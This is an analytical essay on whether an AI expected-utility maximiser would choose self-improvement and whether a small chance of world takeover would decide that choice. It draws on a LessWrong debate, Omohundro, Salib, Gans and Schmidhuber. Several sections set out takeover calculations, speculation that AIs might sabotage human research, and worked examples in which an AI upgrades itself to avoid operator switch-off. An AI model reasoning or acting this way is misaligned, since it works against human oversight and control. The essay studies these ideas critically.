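# Can an expected-utility maximiser value its own next intelligence upgrade, and does a small chance of world takeover decide its choice?

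## The question and the calculation behind it

An agent that could make itself more intelligent has to choose between spending its effort on the upgrade and spending it on something else. Decision theory, the study of how to choose without knowing what will follow, has a standard rule for such cases. For each option, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by that outcome's utility (a number for how much the agent wants it) and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected utility, and an agent that always takes the option with the highest total is an expected-utility maximiser. This rule is hard to apply to an intelligence upgrade because the agent that exists afterwards, the successor, may do things that the present agent cannot foresee. If one possible result is takeover, meaning lasting control of most of the world's resources against human resistance,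 then even a small probability of takeover might outweigh everything else in the sum.

Around 2011, two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued over this question in the comments on *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. Littman, then at Rutgers University, is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (getting machines to learn from rewards). One of the commenters was Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu and ran the series of interviews. He held that no AI could calculate how much expected utility it would gain by moving up a whole level in intelligence, a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. He argued that the AI cannot know where in the space of possible designs the next level lies, what resources the search will take, or how long it will last. He also argued that it cannot recognise the insights that lead there, because any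 insight it could already recognise would belong to its own level.

Kruel made an exception for small steps, about the size of the gap between an average person and Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist famous for her IQ score. An AI can build a slightly altered design, run it and observe the results. So he expected an AI to estimate the value of only the next small step, and to compare it with other uses of the same resources, such as gaining power by other means or pursuing its goal directly.

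The other commenter did not see the difficulty and replied, "It's always possible to assign probabilities, even if you don't have a clue." Assigning utilities seemed trivial to them too. The commenter argued that an AI could roughly estimate its chance of achieving world dominion by vastly improving its intelligence, and that even if the chance was small, the expected utility could be great. A maximiser, unlike a satisficer, would then try to take over the world.

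### Expected utility in numbers

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives a simple starting case. As Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, works it out, a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility theory changes two things in this sum. It puts utilities in place of pounds, since people and machines care about more than money, and it puts credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, in place of objective chances, which the agent usually does not know. For an act *a*, with *S* the set of possible states of the world, *Cr* the credences and *U*(*s*ₐ) the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*, the definition is

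$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Without an upgrade, it will make 100 for certain. With one, it has a 30% chance of making 500 and a 70% chance of breaking down and making none, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 500 = 150. An expected-utility maximiser would therefore upgrade. If the chance of success were only 15%, the expected utility of upgrading would be 75, and the maximiser would stay as it is. A satisficer, on one common definition, accepts any option whose expected utility meets a set target, so with a target of 100 it could choose either option in the first case.

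In this example, utilities are trivial to assign once the outcome is known. One comment in the thread makes the same point by noting that a universe of 1,002 paperclips is 400 units better than a universe of 602. The difficulty is in the earlier step of listing the possible outcomes and weighting them. Kruel said the AI cannot know how many paperclips a far more intelligent successor would make.

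Kruel also worried that people often state goals loosely. Telling an AI to make ten paperclips doesn't specify whether it also cares how fast it makes them, at what cost, or whether they survive the next thousand years. Kruel doubted that such an AI would seize the universe to protect its paperclips, while the other commenter's intuition was that it would try everything. Neither could settle the point, because the instruction does not yet define a utility function, and the answer depends on how the designer completes it.

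### Three claims at 50 per cent

According to the reply, the AI would gain world dominion by improving its intelligence if three conditions hold. The improvement must not use too many resources, it must not take too long, and intelligence must be as useful as it seems, in particular for finding things that nobody knew to look for. The imagined AI gives each condition a probability of 50%. If the three are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

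Read literally, 0.125 is already the probability of dominion, since the three conditions were supposed to be enough for it. The commenter then more carefully multiplies the chance of a successful, vast improvement by the chance of dominion given that success, and guesses that the product is "easily" above 0.05. The commenter gives no figure for the second factor, but if the first is 0.125, the second has to be above 40% for the product to exceed 0.05.

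The result depends heavily on the assumption that the claims are independent. Three claims that each have a 50% chance of being true can all be true together with any probability from 0 to 0.5, depending on how they are related. If general intelligence requires only a few mathematical insights, improvement is probably both cheap and quick, and the claims tend to be true or false together. But an AI may have to buy more hardware to improve quickly. The quick routes would then be the expensive ones, so meeting either of the first two conditions would make the other less likely.

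| How the three claims hang together (each 50% taken alone) | All three true | Dominion, at 40% after success |
|---|---|---|
| Each is true exactly when the others are | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Strong support: the second has an 80% chance given the first, the third 90% given both | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Conflict: the second has a 20% chance given the first, the third 50% given both | 0.05 | 0.02 |
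| The first two exclude each other | 0 | 0 |

So the same three 50% guesses are compatible with a one-in-five chance of dominion and with no chance at all. An AI that really "didn't have a clue" wouldn't know how the three claims depend on each other either, and the answer depends mostly on that. The number of conditions also matters. Kruel objected that the story needs many assumptions to hold at once, and he added others, such as that returns to intelligence do not diminish soon after the human level. Six independent claims at 50% would reduce the chance of success to about 0.016. But anyone can split a claim into more parts, and if every part gets 50% by default, the splitting alone lowers the total.

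A third argument in the thread is more careful. One participant set out six assumptions leading from the record of human technology to the conclusion that people could in principle build systems much better than themselves at developing technology. The participant gave each of the later assumptions a probability conditional on an earlier one (0.99, 0.9, 0.99, 0.95), and the probability of the whole chain came out above 0.8. Kruel objected mainly to the use of numbers at all. He wrote that they suit experiments and game shows, but that forcing them onto informal arguments only disguises intuition and is likely to make an agent with limited computing power fail spectacularly. He still said that, if forced, he would give a 1% chance to the story in which someone soon stumbles on a simple self-improving algorithm that becomes superhuman and takes over the universe, though he would feel uncomfortable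 doing so.

Whether a 5% or 1% chance of takeover justifies an attempt depends on how much takeover is worth. The machine from earlier can make 100 paperclips for certain, and we assume it ends up with none if an attempt fails. If takeover is worth 1,000 paperclips, a 5% chance of it is worth 50, so the machine should not try. If takeover is worth 10,000, the same chance is worth 500, so it should. A 1% chance of 10,000 is worth 100, so the two options tie.

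Littman's answers in the interview would make the first factor much smaller. He put the chance of a human-level AI modifying itself up to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days at "epsilon (essentially zero)". For an AI running at human speed with five years and a fast internet connection, he allowed 1%, because five years is at least enough time for some experiments. He argued that a mind can't "turbocharge" its intelligence by introspection, because intelligence grows by trying things in the world and seeing what works. In his view, a model of the world is excellent for proposing solutions but insufficient for evaluating them.

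If Littman's 1% replaces the 12.5%, the chance of world takeover falls from 0.05 to 0.004. With a prize of 10,000 paperclips, that chance is worth 40 paperclips and the machine's choice reverses, but with a prize of a million it is worth 4,000 and the choice stays the same. The 1% shouldn't carry much weight, since it is one researcher's answer from about 2011, and Littman himself remarked that surveys of this kind reveal more about researchers' state of mind than about the future. He has kept his general outlook since. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) he expects machines as smart as humans eventually, but very far off, and in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025) he insists that people are in charge and programs are not. Neither remark bears on the estimate. His point about experiment does bear on it, and is a better argument than his number.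 If an AI can only learn what an upgrade is worth by trying it out, the second condition, that improvement not take too long, depends on the pace of the outside world as well as on how fast the AI thinks.

### Why almost any goal seems to favour an upgrade

Both commenters assumed that an AI would at least consider improving itself. The statistician I. J. Good had described this idea before the forum existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided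 it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument concerns what such a machine could do. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) explained why it might choose to improve itself. He considers a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and takes those it believes most likely to meet its goals. The system can also change its own software or hardware, and the benefit of such a change lasts for as long as the system runs, unlike that of an ordinary action. Suppose that the paperclip machine makes 100 a day and that an upgrade would stop production for ten days and then raise output by 1%. The machine loses 1,000 paperclips during the upgrade and then makes one extra a day, so it breaks even after about 1,000 days and gains from then on. The same reasoning applies to a machine with a different goal, such as proving theorems. Omohundro called tendencies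 like this one drives, and *The Basic AI Drives* defines them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro also granted that many self-modifications would be bad by the system's own standards, so his argument gives only limited support to the commenter who thought the estimate easy. It gives an agent a reason to look for good upgrades but does not supply the value of any particular one. It works best for changes whose effect the agent can measure, which are the small steps that Kruel had already allowed.

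The commenter conceded that small improvements are easier to estimate, but argued that if intelligence is "scalable", a hundred of them in quick succession would make an AI very powerful. The argument depends on that condition. A hundred improvements of 10% each multiply ability by nearly 14,000, and a hundred of 1% each by about 2.7. If the first step brings 10% and every later step brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain never passes 22%. Kruel suspected something like the last case. He asked whether a Babylonian mathematician whose thinking ran a million times faster would come up with place-value notation in a few days, and thought not. Babylonian scribes did in fact use a place-value system, but his underlying point was that there are no clear signs of where to look for conceptual breakthroughs, so thinking faster may not lead to them much sooner.

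In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI threatens its unimproved original in the same way that a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. This adds to the sum an outcome that the three-claims version leaves out, in which the upgrade succeeds but the agent that made it loses. The weight of that outcome depends on goal preservation, that is, on whether the successor pursues the same goal as its maker. Salib claims only that self-improvement is substantially less likely than people now assume, not that it is impossible or even difficult.

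### Whether an advanced AI must be a maximiser

All of this supposes an agent that maximises expected utility, which is an idealisation. One well-known argument claims that advanced AI will come close to it anyway. Bales reconstructs the argument in order to test it, for AI systems that are roughly a match for humans in their cognitive abilities. It begins with four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

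- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
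- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

A representation theorem shows that any agent that meets all four axioms behaves as if it had credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. The next step in the argument is that an agent that breaks an axiom can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, end up where they began but three pennies poorer. The conclusion is that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, because developers will work hard to make it competent and competent systems do not let others exploit them in this way.

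Bales finds that the argument fails for continuity, because nobody has produced a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates it. The closest case is an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but will never risk C to get A, however small the risk. Such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.01% or any smaller amount. This is odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Someone could argue that advanced AI will avoid this kind of behaviour too, but Bales thinks that is far from clear.

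The gap is a problem for the argument about takeover. If A is takeover, B the safe option and C the AI's destruction, continuity guarantees that some probability of success is high enough to make the gamble worth taking. An AI that violated continuity in the way just described would reject every takeover attempt that carried any risk of destruction, and no known scheme of trades would cause it a certain loss as a result.

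Completeness matters for the other half of the dispute, because an AI that cannot compare an upgrade with the safe option has incomplete preferences. Bales notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that exploitation arguments do not support completeness for AI. Bales suspects that they do, at least for modelling how an AI behaves, but leaves the matter open. Even if he is right, the theorem shows less than the commenter wanted. It implies that the AI acts *as if* it had a credence about the upgrade, but not that the AI ever calculated one or that the credence fits the facts. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI side by side, and thinks that the goals an AI develops will sometimes matter more than which formal rule describes its choices.

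### Taking the reply apart

The short reply on LessWrong contains three claims that need separate arguments. The claim that an AI can make the estimate is true if it means only that the AI can write down a number, which Kruel did himself, though he objected to doing so. It is harder to settle whether the number should guide a choice, because two AIs with the same limited evidence could write down 0.05 and 0.0005 and act in opposite ways without breaking any rule of probability.

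Whether a large prize then decides the choice depends on the utility function. The commenter wrote that the expected utility *could* be great and, a sentence later, that a maximiser *will* try to take over the world. The second claim follows only if the prize is big enough, and for some maximisers no prize is big enough. If the paperclip machine gains nothing from paperclips beyond the two-hundredth, a 5% chance of taking over the world has an expected utility of at most 10, compared with 100 for carrying on as before.

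The reply contains no argument for the claim that a satisficer would behave differently, and the claim does not follow from the definition alone. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, including a takeover attempt whose expected utility is above its target.

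## Valuing a more capable successor without predicting its actions

People often have good reason to expect a good result from choices they could not have predicted, which counts against Kruel's objection that an AI cannot foresee what a far more intelligent successor would do.

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves or Kasparov's replies, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations of a game. According to *Vingean reflection*, a page on Arbital, a former website about mathematics and AI alignment, this gave them a justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. That belief was enough for them to decide to run the program.

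Vingean uncertainty, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means not knowing what a more capable agent will do while being fairly confident of how things will turn out. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such an agent, especially one very similar to oneself, without being able to predict its exact actions. An agent can also reason this way about its own future thoughts. A chess player who decides to think for another minute can't know in advance what they will think, because otherwise they wouldn't need the minute. Arbital adds that the player would not take the minute if they expected to spend it working out how to lose.

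So the programmers relied on believing that Deep Blue was competent and that it was designed to win. A program that searched just as well for losing moves would have been equally hard to predict, but useless to them. An agent considering an upgrade likewise needs to believe that its successor will be competent and will share its goals.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares made this limit on prediction a requirement for formal theories of self-improvement in a 2015 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In the abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reproduces, they argue that an agent able to predict its smarter successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as those successors, so it has to reason about them in abstract terms. They conclude that the usual framework of expected-utility maximisation fails to reflect this. The definition of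 expected utility gives an idea of why, since it contains a term for what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*. If *a* is "build the successor", what happens includes everything the successor goes on to do, so an agent that could fill in that term for every state would already have done the successor's thinking.

Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that use formal proofs about their successors, though they think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. A less demanding approach keeps the expected-utility sum but replaces the successor's unknown actions with a probability that they will be the right ones.

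### What better information is worth

Suppose the paperclip machine has to send its only digger to one of two mines, and only one of them holds metal. It gives the north mine a probability of 0.6 and the south mine 0.4. Choosing the right mine has a utility of 10, and choosing the wrong one has a utility of 0. If the machine chooses now, it sends the digger north, with an expected utility of 6. An upgrade would produce a successor that can read a geological survey, and its reading would be right 80% of the time, whichever mine holds the metal.

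| | Successor reads "north" | Successor reads "south" |
|---|---|---|
| Metal in the north mine (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Metal in the south mine (0.4) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

A reading of "north" raises the probability that the metal is in the north mine from 0.6 to about 0.86, and a reading of "south" raises the probability that it is in the south mine from 0.4 to about 0.73. The successor will therefore follow its reading either way. It finds the metal with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8, so the choice is now worth 8. The machine still can't predict where the digger will go, and gives a probability of only 0.56 that it will go north.

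I. J. Good, whose 1966 paper described the intelligence explosion, proved the general result a year later in a three-page note. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof. An agent can either choose an act now or make a free observation first, with possible results *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. Good showed that

$$\sum_{k}\max_{a}\sum_{s}Cr(s)\,Cr(E_k\mid s)\,U(s_a)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{k}\sum_{s}Cr(s)\,Cr(E_k\mid s)\,U(s_a)$$

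The left side is the expected utility of looking first, where the agent picks the best act for each result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing now, where the agent must pick one act for all results. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best for every result.

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow explain the inequality by comparing it to the choice of a government that wants to maximise the country's total net income and can either impose one tax regime nationwide or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much in total.

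The theorem shows that an agent can value a choice without knowing what the choice will be. But the machine still needs an estimate of how often its successor will be right, which was 80% in the example. A successor that was right 60% of the time would add nothing, because always sending the digger north is right just as often. If the machine thinks 80% and 50% are equally likely to be the true rate, it can average them to 65% and value the upgrade at 6.5. But if it is certain of 80% and the true rate is 50%, it will give up an option worth 6 for one worth 5.

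The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had already separated these two questions in 1931. Torsell describes her two arguments about a series of bets. In the first, she assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies of the events, and shows that a bettor with more evidence will actually win at least as much. In the second, she drops most of that assumption and shows only that the bettor's own *expected* winnings are at least as high. Good's theorem, like the second argument, shows only that an upgrade is worth having by the agent's own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

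Kruel's objection therefore applies more to the successor's reliability than to its actions. Deep Blue's programmers could measure its reliability because chess games are short and the rules determine who has won. A machine considering a small upgrade could similarly have the altered version read a hundred old surveys and count how many it gets right. But it has no such record for a successor a whole level more intelligent.

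Good's theorem also doesn't quite fit the Deep Blue case. Good's agent does not know which observation it will make, but it can already work out what it would choose after each one. Deep Blue saw the same board as everyone else but was better at working out what followed from the position. One can stretch the theorem by treating the result of a long calculation as an observation, as the chess player does with another minute's thought. But standard probability theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, so it gives no guidance on how much a calculation the agent hasn't done is likely to help. A separate problem is that a more intelligent successor might find a third mine that isn't on the machine's list.

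### Conditions on the theorem

Ahmed and Salow list the assumptions of Good's proof. Making the observation must take no money or time and close off no opportunities, and it must not affect the events that any act's success depends on. The agent must choose by expected utility and update by conditionalisation, meaning that when it learns something, it adopts the probabilities it previously held conditional on that thing being true. The agent must also know beforehand that it will do this.

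Upgrades are unlikely to be free. In the mine example, the machine should pay no more than 2 for an upgrade. The condition about knowing beforehand is harder to check, because it concerns how the successor will reason. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that the theorem can fail for agents that forget, think wishfully or take signals at face value. A successor could have one of these faults and still be much better than the machine at reading surveys.

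Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can hurt even an agent with none of these faults. They imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, although the true one is odd. Wherever the hand is, the observer ends up thinking the wrong answer to "odd or even?" is twice as likely as the right one.

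Now suppose someone offers two bets, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, one on odd and one on even. Before looking, the observer should buy neither. After looking, the observer gives one of them a 67% chance of winning, buys it and always loses. Since the observer can work all this out in advance, it is better not to look. An observer who knew the setup and exactly which range they saw could infer the exact position, but Ahmed and Salow answer that the observer cannot tell exactly which range it is. They accept that this is disputed, and claim only that Good's theorem is not as obviously true as it appears.

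A different kind of failure seems more likely to matter for upgrades. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), a note on decision theory, describes a case in which a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take by default and has put a dollar in that one. A bystander who saw this offers the person a slip of paper naming the box with the dollar, and the person is 90% confident that the slip is right. By the paper's calculation, which assumes causal decision theory (judging an act by what it would cause), the person can expect the full dollar without reading the slip but only 90 cents after reading it. The psychologist has fitted the payoffs to the person's present way of choosing. Operators may likewise have built a factory around a machine's habits, and a successor with different habits could then do worse there even though it knows more.

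### When the successor may lose the goal

So far the successor has wanted the same thing as the machine. Suppose instead that the upgrade destroys the goal with probability *q* and that the successor is then worth nothing to the machine. The upgrade is worth (1 − *q*) × 8, which is more than 6 only if *q* is below 0.25. More generally, let *V* be the value of a successor that keeps the goal, *L* the value of one that loses it, and *S* the value of not upgrading, with *V* larger than both. The upgrade has the higher expected utility when

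$$q<\frac{V-S}{V-L}$$

The machine judges all three by its present goal. A successor with a slightly different goal might still make some paperclips, and if that were worth 4, the limit on *q* would rise to 0.5. If the successor melted down paperclips the machine had already made, and that were worth −8, the limit would fall to 0.125. The value of a successor that keeps the goal can matter much more than either change. If that successor were worth 6,000 and one that lost the goal were worth nothing, the machine should upgrade even with a 99.8% chance of losing the goal.

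Small steps make it easier to measure competence, as Kruel said, but each is another chance to lose the goal. If the goal has an independent 99% chance of surviving each of 100 steps, its chance of surviving them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The total risk would stay below the 25% limit from the mine example only if the risk at each step were below about 0.29%.

Whether a 37% chance is good enough depends on how much each step raises output. If each step raises it by 1%, the expected output is about 0.99 times the original, so the machine would do slightly better to stay as it is. If each step raises it by 10%, the expected output is about 5,000 times the original, despite the same risk. If the gain starts at 10% and halves with each step, only the first four steps raise expected output, and a machine that stops there can expect about 15% more output.

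The 37% figure also depends on the steps being independent. If the agent copies its goal by the same method each time, and that method either always works or always fails, then a 99% chance that the method works gives a 99% chance that the goal survives the whole series. Errors could also build on each other, since a successor with a slightly altered goal will try to preserve the altered version. The original agent can't count on its successors to notice the error, because each one will use its own goal to decide whether to continue or stop.

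### Salib's case against self-improvement

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI would find it about as hard to pass on its goal to a more capable AI as humans find it to give AI their goals. Copying the function that its developers used to reward it in training gives the AI no advantage if that function rewards it for its own output. A copy of the paperclip machine's function would then reward the successor for the paperclips the successor makes, and the machine would have built a stronger competitor. Salib expects goals of this kind to be the default, because training works best when it rewards a system for what the system itself does.

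The machine could try to avoid the rivalry by having both systems serve one shared function, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system. Salib thinks this would fail too, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which took one key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so it learned to collect every key. In an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

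A machine that developers rewarded for making paperclips might come to care about bending metal. If it retrained itself with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original machine, which cares about bending, would consider the retraining a failure. The machine also couldn't easily copy what it cares about into the successor, because that is spread over billions of parameters that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

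This is a good reason to expect a high *q* for systems that learn their goals in training. It applies much less to the idealised maximiser, whose utility function is explicit. Salib grants that two AIs that both received credit for every paperclip in the universe would have perfectly matching goals, so his argument depends on how an AI acquires its goal.

He then asks when an AI would recognise the danger. The answer depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, understanding the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

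| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improve at first, then pause until it can align successors |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improve to the limit without a pause |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Wait until it has the other two |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Wait until it has the other two |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improve to the limit as soon as it can |
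| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improve to the limit as soon as it can |

Salib considers the order "risk, improvement, alignment" by far the most likely, since easier problems usually get solved first. To see the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must understand this and also do advanced machine-learning research. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. He adds that if alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, humans would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

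From this he predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". His evidence about real systems dates from May 2024, so it can't be assumed to apply to current models. At that time, GPT-4 could explain the risk arguments, including the version about one AI building another, but did not yet seem very good at machine-learning research. The prediction is hard to test while humans decide whether to build the next model, because AI may keep improving regardless of what existing systems would prefer.

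The argument's weak point is the step from understanding a risk to refusing it. A maximiser that understands the risk includes *q* in its expected-utility sum, which may still favour the upgrade if the prize is large. Salib gives reasons to think *q* is well above zero, but the maximiser also has to know how *V* compares with *S*.

### Gans's model of an AI that stays weak

The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. He ranks people by strength *s* from 0 to 1. Let *f*(*s*) be the resources held by people of strength *s*, and *c*(*y*) what it costs an AI to reach strength *y*. With π for the utility the AI gets from resources, it chooses *y* to maximise

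$$\pi\left(\int_0^y f(s)\,ds-c(y)\right)$$

If *f*(*s*) is greater than the marginal cost *c*′(*s*) at every level of strength, becoming slightly stronger always brings in more resources than it uses. The AI therefore continues until it is as strong as the strongest person, and takes everything. So Gans accepts that a paperclip maker could have reason to take over the world, but he questions how it would get the strength.

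Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. The paperclip AI then faces what he calls a control problem, which arises when the new AI has different interests from its maker, is stronger than its maker, and wants more resources than its maker and the weaker agents hold between them. A specialist in power would spend everything on more power, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some. Gans proves that under these assumptions the paperclip AI will never switch the specialist on. It will still use specialist research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them and they have the same reason not to create a specialist in power.

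Gans discusses two ways around the proof's assumptions. First, the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be quite certain its job was done, so it might keep accumulating power with resources its maker wanted for paperclips. Second, an AI might be able to improve itself directly while remaining committed to its original goal. The argument would then fail, and takeover would be possible again. Gans says his paper can't settle whether such self-improvement is possible.

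Salib considers these assumptions strong, and his own argument does not rely on them. Gans published a journal version in *AI & Society* in 2026. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column about the model, he warned that the greater risk is a human who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power. His result does not protect against that, because the specialist AI would already exist.

In effect, *q* is 1 in the model for any upgrade that increases power. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the column, also titled *AI and the paperclip problem*, objected that the AI doesn't have to be confident of success. The commenter argued that if its utility is linear in paperclips, it will improve itself given any chance of keeping the goal, because success would bring an astronomical number of them. "Any chance" is too strong, since a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough only if success would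 bring more than a thousand times as many paperclips as the safe option. But the objection does show that a maximiser might accept a much lower *q* than a cautious human would.

The same commenter pointed out that an AI has code describing its goal, which should be easier to copy than human morality. Another replied that having the code doesn't mean having it in a module that can be removed and reused. Salib makes a similar point about goals spread over billions of parameters, so here too the answer depends on how the AI was built.

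A large prize isn't enough to defeat Salib's argument, because his AIs put off improving themselves until they can do it safely. Suppose that a successor with the right goal is worth 600, and that an upgrade today has a 50% chance of keeping the goal, so it is worth 300. If alignment research would first raise that chance to 95%, waiting is worth 570. The machine should then wait unless delay would lose too much value or make it too likely to lose its chance to upgrade. If it loses that chance with probability *d*, and then gets nothing, waiting is worth 570 × (1 − *d*), which is better than upgrading today as long as *d* is below about 0.47.

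### Safer upgrades, rivals and replacement

Hardware upgrades put an AI's goal at relatively little risk, because faster processors or added memory would leave the code that embodies the goal unchanged. Salib accepts that the risk is relatively low but doubts that such upgrades are entirely safe. A human mind running on a computer at enormous speed would have different opportunities and would find it hard to deal with a slow physical world, so its priorities might change. The same could happen to a faster AI. Salib adds that, to get better hardware, an AI might have to build something like a semiconductor factory, which humans might notice.

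An AI could also run many copies of itself. Salib objects that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways their members never intended. An AI could limit these risks by deleting each copy after its task and forbidding copies of copies. *q* would still not be zero, but it only has to be small relative to the gain. A processor that raises output by 10% is worth installing if the risk to the goal is below about 9%. These upgrades are a serious exception to Salib's conclusion, and they could make an AI much more capable if it mainly lacks speed and copies. If it needs new ideas, it will eventually have to consider changes that could affect what it wants.

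Rivals are a problem for Salib's argument even if most AIs reason as he expects. If each of 100 AIs independently has a 99% chance of declining to build a more capable successor, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead. That AI might have misjudged the risk, or might have no stable goal to protect. The others would then face a more capable AI anyway, which makes waiting less attractive.

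Salib expects AIs to handle this better than humans have. They might show each other their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans. At first there would also be very few AIs able to improve themselves, and a single one would not need to coordinate with any others. He suggests that AI development may be more like a stag hunt, in which holding back is best for everyone as long as everyone else does too, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. But the number of capable AIs would grow as humans built more of them. Salib raises the possibility that the AIs could respond by sabotaging human research, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to code, though that would be a large undertaking.

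An AI that expects its operators to replace it has less to lose from a risky upgrade. Salib observes that humans are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress, but it can also be a reason to upgrade. In the mine example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will switch the machine off before it can send out the digger. Staying as it is would then be worth only 3, and an upgrade worth 8 if the goal survives would be the better choice at any *q* below 0.625. If the switch-off were certain, any chance of keeping the goal would justify the upgrade.

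These figures assume that the upgrade saves the machine from replacement. If the operators would be just as likely to switch off the successor, the upgrade's value is also halved, and the limit on *q* goes back to 0.25. What would replace the machine also matters. If the operators install a better paperclip maker, a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist loses nothing, but one that cares about the paperclips it makes itself loses everything.

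## Justifying an upgrade by proof or by test

In the mine example, the paperclip machine had to know how often its successor would be right and how likely the successor was to keep the goal, and the example supplied both numbers. A real agent would need a way to justify them. It could try to prove, from a description of itself and its surroundings, that an upgrade is better than the alternatives, or it could build the successor and test how well it performs.

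### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presents his design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The program begins with two parts. One acts in the world by some ordinary method, which may be far from the best available. The other, the proof searcher, works from a list of axioms. These state how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what the program's own code is, what each computation costs, what the designer knows about the environment, and what counts as utility. Utility is typically the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

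$$u=E\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher runs many short programs, each of which can write down a candidate rewrite and build a proof about it step by step. It is looking for a proof that, at a particular time shortly ahead,

$$u(\text{rewrite})>u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

When the machine finds a proof, it checks that the time for the switch has not passed and then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

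Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes any better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose the paperclip machine will make 100 paperclips with its present code and has found a rewrite that would raise the total to 105. Another week of searching has a 50% chance of finding a rewrite worth 120, and if it fails, the machine can still use the first one. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 105 = 112.5 paperclips, so the machine should not rewrite itself yet. If the delay would reduce the total by 10 paperclips, waiting is worth only 102.5, and the machine should rewrite itself now. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is the general result that, as long as the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for a different one.

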